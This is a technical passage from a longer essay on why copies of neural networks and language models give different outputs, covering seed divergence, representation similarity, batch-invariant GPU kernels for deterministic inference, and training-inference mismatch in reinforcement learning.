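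*Fine-tuning*, which means training a pretrained model further on a new task, was generally orders of magnitude more stable than training from random weights. But fine-tuned copies can still diverge, even after long pretraining. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on two of their language tasks, the version with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a model with billions of weights, less stable on mathematics problems in some cases.

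### What equal accuracy leaves out

Models can get similar scores on standard measures even when their weights have almost nothing in common. The two reruns by Chang and colleagues averaged 0.581 and 0.578 across ten benchmarks, compared with a mean of 0.579 for three released runs on the same data. Their *held-out loss*, the average penalty for giving the true next token of unseen text a low probability, was 2.649 and 2.652, compared with 2.655 for the released runs. Refusal rates on each of several thousand harmful prompts, after correction for sampling noise, correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run but had separate safety training, 0.844 between reruns from one seed, and 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data.

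So two models can look interchangeable on average but refuse different requests. The main comparison is unusually broad, covering 150 models and 25 sets of training data. The 0.984 and 0.811 results came in the same order in all 25 sets. However, the models all came from a single family and had at most a billion weights. The automatic judge also mistook many refusals for compliance. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, they found a gap in the same direction, but with a wide margin of error.

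Mutlu examined both the internals and the answers of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixed batches of all ten digits. Mutlu compared the networks at the first checkpoint where both were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met both conditions within 10,000 training updates.

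The internal difference was one minus the average CKA of two layers, so zero would mean a perfect match. It averaged 0.139 over the 16 pairs, and the paired networks gave different answers on about 3.1% of images. More training on the shared data didn't make the networks match. In a separate experiment with five pairs and 50,000 updates, the internal difference was 0.190 and the disagreement was 2.9%. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the internal difference was still growing. The split into low and high digits wasn't the cause, because five pairs that learned upright and sideways versions of all ten digits had an internal difference of 0.162 and disagreed on 3.2% of images.

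To test whether one history had lost information that the other kept, Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers (*probes*) on their last hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the probes' average accuracy differed between the two histories by only 0.09 percentage points, within the half-point margin that Mutlu had set in advance for counting them as equal. With 50 images per digit, the difference was 0.58 points. Both histories therefore left the networks with nearly the same information about the digits, but one left it in a form that was slightly easier to learn from when labels were scarce.

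Networks with equal information still made different mistakes. After 10,000 updates, the two histories had average error rates of about 1.40% and 1.52%, which add up to about 2.91%, and the networks disagreed on 2.74% of images. If these figures refer to the same images, both networks in a pair misclassified at most about 0.17% of them, so each network correctly classified most of the images that the other got wrong.

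A single author ran these experiments, using one small network design and an easy dataset. They also lack an important control, which is a set of pairs that learned the digits in the same order but from different seeds. Changing a single weight can make two runs diverge, so some of the 0.139 might have appeared even without reversing the task order. The experiments show that networks with matched accuracy can differ in their internals and their answers, but not how much the training history contributed.

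They also leave open whether the internal difference caused the disagreement. There are two hints that it did. One of Mutlu's variations replaced the ReLU function with one that lets a little of each negative number through. The internal difference fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and the disagreement from 2.6% to 1.4%, but with only five pairs the internal change wasn't statistically significant. Kwok and colleagues averaged the output scores of the original and nudged copies, which improves accuracy mainly when the copies make different mistakes. The combined accuracy rose with the distance between the copies' representations, but this trend failed for a vision transformer, another kind of image network, fine-tuned on a set of 100 image classes. In some set-ups, copies that are further apart internally seem to make mistakes that differ more, but an operator can't rely on this in a new set-up.

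### Which words language models disagree on

Language models allow a finer comparison, because each copy gives a whole probability distribution at every token. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It measures the KL divergence between seeds on 4,662 tokens of text at many points in training and finds four phases.

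| Training step | Agreement between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Steady | Almost nothing, so every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use context, in a different way for each seed |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest | How to make better use of longer contexts |

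In the third phase, the loss of every model keeps falling while the models move apart. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose there are four possible tokens and the first is correct. Two untrained copies give each token a probability of 25%, so the KL divergence between them is zero and each has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Later, one copy gives the tokens 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, and the other gives them 60%, 5%, 30% and 5%. Both losses have fallen to 0.51, but the KL divergence has risen to 0.45 because the copies have different second choices. Greedy decoding wouldn't show this difference, since both copies choose the first token, but sampling would.

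Fehlauer and colleagues found that by the end of training, the seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than they had been before training. Untrained models are a strict comparison, though, because they all spread their probability almost evenly and so already agree closely. Larger models came back together faster, which is encouraging for the much larger models in commercial use, but the largest tested had only 410 million weights, and the test text was a small English sample. The same broad pattern appeared in a grammar test and, for the later phases, in a set of BERT models.

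Differences between seeds are similarly concentrated in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which trained language models from three seeds and tested their grammar under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. It converted accuracy into a learning score from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the best and worst seeds. The median gap was only 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.160 or more. The paper concludes that the results are stable overall, which is reasonable for its purposes, but someone whose application depends on one of the combinations in that tenth would not consider them stable.

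### High similarity with different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a similarity score can predict whether two models will give the same answer. If it could, an operator could check internals and skip much of the output testing. The paper's main comparison covers 14 language models from 8 families, such as Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at a "decision" point. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

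The evidence that models process a question similarly and then reason differently is inconclusive. The models compared have different designs and training data, so the 0.274 is weak evidence about two copies of one model. The decision point is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly, which may not be where the model's answer becomes fixed. All the activations come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. In a separate comparison by depth, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with a drop to 0.274.

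The weaknesses of CKA described earlier could also explain part of the drop, since 800 inputs is a small sample for layers with thousands of units and a few extreme activations can distort the score.

Usama and Chang also sorted problems by whether two models agreed, which gives an operator more useful information. CKA was higher on average where the models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). The groups contained different numbers of problems, which can itself change CKA, so I wouldn't trust the direction of the difference. But the result does show that two models can give different answers even when their CKA is above 0.9.

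They also changed the models' internals directly. When they removed the directions that best predicted whether a model would be correct, an average of 5.5% of predictions changed, on problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved. Switching off a single attention head (one of the many components that carry information between tokens) changed up to 63% of a small model's predictions in a test on 30 problems. The 63% is the largest effect among the heads tested and the 5.5% is an average, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the effect of an internal change depends on which part of the computation it changes.

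### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as separately trained models grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models differ in design, objective and data. One reason they give is that larger models must handle more tasks, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. If they are right, separate training runs of one model should be especially likely to converge, because they share everything except their randomness.

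Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested two possible causes of convergence. They trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, varying how much training data or how many tasks each pair shared. In nearly every case, pairs with more overlap of either kind had more similar representations, and the two kinds together had the strongest effect. Because models that share more tasks usually share more data as well, they also made pictures containing both a coloured shape and a digit, so that two classifiers could be trained on the same pictures while one learned the shapes and the other the digits. The results support the claim that shared tasks produce similar representations. They also support a more mundane explanation for the similarity of commercial models, which is that their developers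 train them on much of the same internet text.

Some work on seeds points the same way. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small language models trained from four seeds, although it examined only one of them closely. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the pattern of CKA scores between a model's own layers was nearly the same across three seeds, which means the three models organised their layers similarly. It doesn't establish that a given layer in one model matches the same layer in another, because activations were not compared between models.

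Usama and Chang, the newest critics, found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They argue that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and that training pushes models apart, though the small number of inputs may have inflated the figure for untrained models. They also found more similarity on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), and the gap persisted when they added two models of about 70 billion weights. A hypothesis that models converge on reality would seem to predict the opposite, which is what they found in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

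Most of the support for the hypothesis concerns the coarse layout of representations over ordinary inputs, while the disagreements between models trained with different seeds are concentrated on rare tokens and a minority of tasks. The same pair of models can show both patterns, so an operator would still need to test critical cases even if the hypothesis is right.

### When a difference changes the answer

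Under greedy decoding, an internal difference changes the next token only if it reverses the order of the top two candidates' scores. In the refund example, it must shift the gap between those scores by more than 1.15 to change the action. Yuan and colleagues' near-tie between "have" and "know" corresponds to a gap of about 0.0002, so a shift several thousand times smaller is enough. Sampling has no such threshold, and any change in the probabilities slightly changes how often each answer appears.

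An internal difference is therefore harmless to someone who uses only the outputs if the later layers cancel or ignore it, as with swapped units. It is also harmless under greedy decoding if it is too small to close the gap on any input that matters. For example, Chang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of twelve models with the same starting weights and seed, but divided the work differently among the GPUs. The two versions of each model had weights 8.97 apart on average, about a quarter of the distance that a new fine-tuning seed produces. Yet by the same per-prompt measure as before, the two versions correlated at 0.9999 on average, with no detectable difference between them. A difference that never reaches the output still matters to anyone who reads or reuses the activations.

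Copies can disagree on ambiguous inputs because the gap between the top outputs is small. They can also disagree on rare inputs, partly because training provides few examples of them and the average loss gives them little weight, so separate training runs are more likely to handle them differently. This explanation is partly an inference. Two copies can be equally confident about a rare input and still disagree, so checking only near-ties would miss some disagreements.

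Average accuracy can't distinguish a harmless difference between copies from one that affects only unusual inputs. Suppose two copies answer 10,000 yes-or-no requests, 50 of which are unusual. They give identical answers to the other 9,950, but of the unusual ones, the first copy answers 25 correctly and the second answers only the other 25 correctly. Their accuracies are identical, as they would be if the copies differed only in the order of their units, yet they disagree on every unusual request. Even the overall disagreement rate is only 0.5%, which is another reason to test critical cases separately.

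## Getting the same answer from copies with the same weights

Rounding alone can make copies with identical weights give different replies to the same prompt, even under greedy decoding. A rounding error goes through several steps before it changes the reply, and the remedies act on different steps.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

BF16, the 16-bit format that language models usually use, can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result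 for these numbers.

The order of additions can change because of how GPUs divide up work. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU's many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that uses two cores to add up the numbers a, b, c and d in each row of a table. If the table has one row, the kernel splits the row so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the table has four rows, both cores have enough work without splitting any row, so each takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

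In a server, the rows come from all the requests processed together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the order in which the server adds up the numbers for a given request. The slightly different sums change the activations and therefore the scores of the candidate tokens. When Fu and colleagues repeated questions 50 times alongside varying other requests, about 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. But when the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the replies then continue from different texts.

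*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Both are correct, but the 992 texts later split further. When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

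### What the concurrency account leaves out

A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that GPU cores work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the additions is unpredictable too. Some kernels behave this way because they use *atomic adds*, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes.

But Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model typically uses no atomic adds when it answers. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, even though the cores run concurrently. However, multiplying the first row of a large matrix on its own gives a different result for that row than multiplying it with the other rows. So a server can be deterministic, always giving the same results for the same set of requests processed together, and still look random to a user who controls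 only one of those requests. This also applies to servers that use CPUs or TPUs.

This distinction makes the problem easier to fix. It's enough to choose kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, without controlling which core finishes first.

Concurrency does matter in training, because the backward pass of attention, which computes how to adjust the weights, often uses atomic adds. This fits Chang and colleagues' suspicion about why their pretraining reruns diverged. Thinking Machines Lab's account also doesn't cover additions across several GPUs, which cause separate problems.

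### How often replies diverge

Longer replies are less likely to match in full. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a reply of n tokens stays the same with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For 200 tokens this is 0.980, so about 2% of replies diverge. For 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write on a hard problem, it is 0.368, so about 63% diverge.

Treating flips as independent and equally likely at every token is a simplification. In the Feynman test, all the runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, two runs picked at random had about a 1.6% chance of differing (2 × 0.008 × 0.992), 160 times the rate assumed above. Near-ties may also be concentrated in certain prompts. If half of all prompts had no near-ties and the other half had flips at twice the assumed rate, 43% of the 10,000-token replies would diverge instead of 63%. Flips can also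 come in groups, because a change in the server's load affects the rounding for every token it computes while the change lasts.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows that a single example can be unreliable. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. The text changed only in the batch of eight identical prompts, where it diverged at token 58. When he repeated the whole comparison five times, the model produced the same text throughout.

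Copies of a reasoning model are more likely to diverge because they write long replies and often have near-ties between possible next tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition under the 12 hardware and batch settings described earlier. With greedy decoding in BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points. It fell to 5.74 in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than BF16, and to zero in FP32. Reply length also varied in BF16, where the standard deviation per problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

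The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to a little under three problems, since the competition has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Yet over 90% of its replies on that set diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Nearly every reply can therefore differ while the average score hardly changes. Someone comparing two models on a large test might not notice a problem, even though attempts to replay a conversation would fail almost every time.

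It isn't clear whether smaller batches make replies more consistent. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs.

### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

A kernel has *batch invariance* if a request gets the same result regardless of which or how many other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab identifies RMSNorm (a rescaling step), matrix multiplication and attention as the three operations in a language model that need care to make batch-invariant. The other operations treat each number separately, so they have no sums whose order could change.

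For RMSNorm, the simplest solution is to always process each row on a single core. Some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but small batches run quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles one version of the kernel and uses it for every batch size, whereas an ordinary library would switch versions to suit the load. The single kernel runs at about 80% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library.

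Attention is harder. To produce a new token, the model combines information from all the tokens before it. The server stores their attention keys and values in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. When the model writes one token at a time, the sum over this cache is often too long for one core to compute quickly, so kernels split it into pieces. They usually choose the number of pieces to suit the load. With 1,000 stored tokens, a kernel might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another, which changes the order of addition. The lab's solution is to fix the *size* of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the kernel always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

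The server must also split prompts consistently. It often processes a long prompt in chunks so that other users don't have to wait, and the space left in a chunk depends on their requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 post about the serving program SGLang, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, and attention computed in pieces of 2,048 tokens. The first prompt and one piece of the second fill 8,048 tokens of a chunk. SGLang would normally fill the remaining 144 with the start of the second prompt's next piece, splitting that piece in two. In deterministic mode, it leaves them empty and processes the whole piece in the next chunk.

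### What deterministic modes cover in practice

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open serving program, now offer modes based on these methods. LMSYS ran each of its tests on Qwen3-8B 50 times and found only one distinct output per prompt in deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to later versions, comparing every bit of the scores for all candidate tokens. The test varied the batch, the chunks in which the server read the prompt, whether the model had written a text token by token or read it all at once, and whether the server reused stored results for the start of a prompt. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched exactly. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

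| Model and serving mode | Batch | Chunks | Written or read | Reused start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM batch-invariant | All | All | All | All |
| Llama3.1-8B, SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | All | All | All | All |
| Llama3.1-8B, SGLang deterministic, Triton | All | All | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
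| Gemma3-4B, vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

A mismatch here can be a single bit, so it may not change the text, and Qin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a bug. But an operator who saw only the results for Llama would have been wrongly confident about Gemma. The "written or read" column matters for audits because an auditor who feeds a logged reply back into the model to check its probabilities is making this comparison. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to this kind of mismatch.

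Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, that chooses its kernels based only on the model and the installation, not on the load. They proved that its results don't depend on batching or cache reuse, assuming among other things that the compiler works correctly. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The proof covers only consistency, so it doesn't rule out a system that computes the same wrong answer every time.

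### What consistency costs

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 with an improved attention kernel. Later the same month, LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% for the two faster of its three sets of attention kernels.

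More recent figures aren't all better. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels raised the time for one generation step with 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Across their full tests, the kernels reduced the number of tokens served per second by up to 74%. Most of the extra time went on matrix multiplication, where a fixed order prevents the kernel from splitting long sums when that would be faster. Their main models were much larger than Qwen3-8B, and the serving program also affects speed. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

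One user's request for consistent answers can also slow everyone else down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which adding a single deterministic request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of this slowdown by keeping the batch size constant. With a fixed batch size, most ordinary kernels give a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch. CoRun therefore processes each prompt separately, then fills the batch to its maximum size with dummy entries during generation. It still needs special handling for attention and for sums across GPUs, whose order can depend on position. The generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, and CoRun served 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. Processing the dummy entries wastes computation, so the method probably suits busy servers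 best.

### Higher precision

Fixed kernels make the rounding errors repeatable but don't remove them. Higher precision makes the errors so small that they rarely change which token the model picks. Yuan and colleagues' near-perfect FP32 results held across different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and types of GPU, a wider range of changes than batch invariance covers. But running everything in FP32 takes twice as much memory and twice as long as running it in BF16.

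Their lower-memory method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits (BF16) and computes in 32 (FP32). It converts each weight table to FP32 when the model reaches it and does the multiplication before moving on to the next, so only one table at a time takes up the larger format. The conversion loses nothing, because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. Because its arithmetic is still in FP32, it shouldn't be expected to recover much of the lost speed.

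A very close tie can still flip in either version. A fixed order is better for replay, where a single failure can matter. Higher precision may be enough for benchmark scores, and it needs no special kernels.

### Different numbers of GPUs

Operators often divide each weight table of a large model among several GPUs, a method called *tensor parallelism*. Two replicas on nodes with different numbers of GPUs can then produce different outputs even if every kernel is batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the layers where each GPU computes part of every output and the GPUs then add their parts together. If an output is the sum of eight products, one GPU adds them one after another, while two GPUs add four each and then combine the two totals.

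One solution is to fix the order of additions in advance as a tree. The products are added in pairs, then the resulting sums are added in pairs, and so on. One GPU can compute the whole tree, or two GPUs can each compute half of it and combine their results at the top, so the order is the same either way.

The tests used 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, with fixed sampling seeds. Over these 12 settings, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 distinct replies per AIME problem in ordinary BF16, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels alone, and exactly 1 with the tree added. Batch-invariant kernels alone gave one reply at every batch size with one GPU and another with two, but replies varied with batch size on four or eight. That allows up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 distinct replies, close to the measured 7.87. The full method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 in a test on four GPUs.

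### Matching hardware and software

Even with all these measures, replicas may produce different outputs if they run on different kinds of GPU, because GPU designs can differ in the instructions they use for matrix multiplication. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version and number format from CoRun's guarantee. An operator who needs bit-identical outputs should use one GPU model with the same drivers, libraries and serving program.

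Copies with the same weights can give different answers even when they run on the same serving program. Verma switched vLLM between two sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and changed nothing else. The output text changed on 52% to 55% of 256 school mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B, 39% for a Llama model and 43% for a Mistral model. When he reran Qwen3-8B without switching kernels, the text changed on under 1% of the problems, so the kernels were almost certainly responsible. Such differences make it harder to tell from outside whether a provider has changed its model.

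A copy's output can also depend on which prompts its server has already processed. *Prefix caching* lets a server reuse its KV cache when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as shared instructions. Turning it on changed 30% to 52% of texts in Verma's first tests. He then tested three models on five sets of 200 mathematics problems. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each model, but between 1.1% and 2.0% of all answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. A customer-service operator might accept these changes, but someone replaying a log would have to reproduce the state of the cache or turn caching off.

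### Models with experts

Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores. The router's choice is another place where a rounding error can flip a near-tie. If the last expert chosen scores 0.301 and the next scores 0.300, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. The resulting change in the activations depends on how much the two experts differ, and it can be far larger than the original error. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider numerical mismatches much more severe in these models.

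There is little direct evidence that routing in mixture-of-experts models makes outputs vary more. In Verma's first comparison across five batch conditions, a mixture-of-experts model gave four distinct texts and an ordinary model gave two. That difference didn't hold consistently over five repeats. Two ordinary Qwen models gave one and two texts, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model gave two, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts, averaged 3.8. The models also differ in size and design, and Verma didn't record which experts each model used, so his results can't show that routing caused the extra variation.

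The remedy for mixture-of-experts models is the same as for other models, because a router picks the same experts when its inputs and arithmetic are identical. The model in the Feynman test was a mixture of experts, and it produced 1,000 identical texts with batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues also got identical outputs from DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture-of-experts model. SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support these models when LMSYS announced it.

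### Whether determinism hides a model's variability

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making deterministic output the default goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over replies and a single fixed reply hides most of it. The paper reports that testing one greedy reply per prompt makes models look more reliable than they are and misses rare dangerous replies that repeated sampling reveals. In the earlier refund example, a greedy test would never show that the model denies the request about 2% of the time when it samples.

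This is a good argument against testing only greedy replies, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels, because an operator can control repeatability and sampling separately. In SGLang, each request can have its own seed. SGLang uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so SGLang still picks each token with its intended probability.

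In the refund example, the scores were 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. If a seed adds 0.2, 1.7, −0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 2.7, 3.05, 0.7 and −0.5, and the model escalates the case. It will escalate every time with that seed, provided the scores are repeatable. Other seeds can lead to other actions, so a tester can run 1,000 seeds to look for rare denials and then replay any that turn up.

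Rounding noise is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling. Under greedy decoding, it changes the reply only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so no realistic amount of it would reveal the 2% of denials. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the two, and one of the goals they prefer is a distribution of replies that stays stable across hardware and batches. Deterministic kernels help, but for many uses the slowdown they cause is a reason to accept less stability.

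## Keeping the generating and learning copies aligned in reinforcement learning

When a model only answers questions, a rounding error can change a reply but not the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so a numerical difference between two copies can affect the weights and grow.

### One copy writes and the other learns

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training code then adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more probable. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *QaRL* that writing the answers takes about 70% of the total time, so developers usually run two copies of the model. The *generator* writes answers in a fast serving program such as vLLM. The *trainer* computes the probability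 of each token in those answers and works out the weight update. The generator then loads the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Even with the same weights, the two copies give the same token slightly different probabilities, mainly because they use different kernels. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the generator's most probable token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon with a line break.

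If every answer earned a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, so the updates should average to zero. They do if the answers are sampled from the learning copy's own probabilities, but Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that they don't if another copy generated the answers.

For example, suppose the trainer gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the generator gives them 62% and 38%. The update raises the first token's score by an amount proportional to 0.4 each time that token is sampled, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6 each time the second is sampled. If the tokens were sampled with the trainer's probabilities, these changes would average 0.60 × 0.4 − 0.40 × 0.6 = 0. With the generator's, they average 0.62 × 0.4 − 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.02, so the trainer moves towards the generator even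 though both tokens earn the same reward.

If the generator never changed, the trainer would catch up with it and stop. But the generator loads the trainer's new weights after each update, and its different arithmetic can put it ahead again in the same direction. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this repeated push is the main reason reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small mismatches. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers, as many methods do, makes the push smaller but doesn't remove it.

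### Measuring the mismatch

A token's *mismatch ratio* is the trainer's probability for it divided by the generator's, given the same preceding text. In the example, the ratios are 0.60/0.62 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.38 = 1.05.

The ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the generator's depends on both how much the copies disagree and how probable the token is. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by comparing odds. If the trainer's odds for a token are 1.5 times the generator's, the ratio is 1.005 when the trainer's probability is 99%, but 1.45 when it is 10%.

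The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token had a ratio of 0.999, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a ratio of 0.37. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the mismatch that remains. For each generated token, they subtract the trainer's log probability from the generator's, then average over all tokens to estimate the KL divergence per token. The estimate was 0.0008 nats for a standard vLLM generator in BF16.

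Over an average answer of 7,538 tokens, this adds up to about 6 nats, so an answer was typically about 400 times as probable under the generator as under the trainer. This figure is rough because answers vary, and both the mismatch and the answer length can change during training.

A KL divergence of 0.0008 corresponds to a typical difference in probability of about 4%, not 0.08%, because for small gaps KL divergence is about half the average squared difference in log probability. A few tokens differ far more. Zhong and colleagues found that the largest log difference in a batch could reach about 1, at which point one copy's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

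Much of the 0.0008 may be noise within the serving program. When Yu, Wang and colleagues had the standard generator rescore its own answers on a small set of problems, they still measured about 0.0006.

### Correcting the update

*Importance weighting* multiplies each token's update by its mismatch ratio. In the example, the generator picks the first token slightly too often, and the weight of 0.97 corrects for this exactly. But large weights can make updates noisy. If the trainer gives a token a 10% probability and the generator gives it 0.1%, its weight is 100, and it can dominate the update. Developers therefore limit the weights or use a different correction.

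| Correction | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weighting | Multiplies each token's update by its ratio | Stability, because a few tokens can get huge weights |
| Clipping | Caps the ratio, for example at 2 | Exactness, because tokens above the cap count too little |
| Masking | Skips tokens whose ratio is outside a set range | Anything the model could have learned from those tokens |
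| Rejecting answers | Drops an answer if its total mismatch is too large | Whole answers, and long ones are more likely to exceed the limit |
| Score centering | Subtracts the average push caused by the mismatch (0.02 in the example) | Some accuracy when the copies are far apart, because it still learns from the generator's mix of tokens |

A badly chosen cap on the correction can do more harm than the mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model on school mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. It scored 28.9% before training, 31.0% after training with no correction, 31.4% with a cap of 2, and 8.9% with a cap of 1.13. It scored 34.8% with their own method, which lowers the cap as a token's probability rises, from about 3.1 at 10% probability to 1.2 at 90%. Masking gave 34.2%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with three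 seeds.

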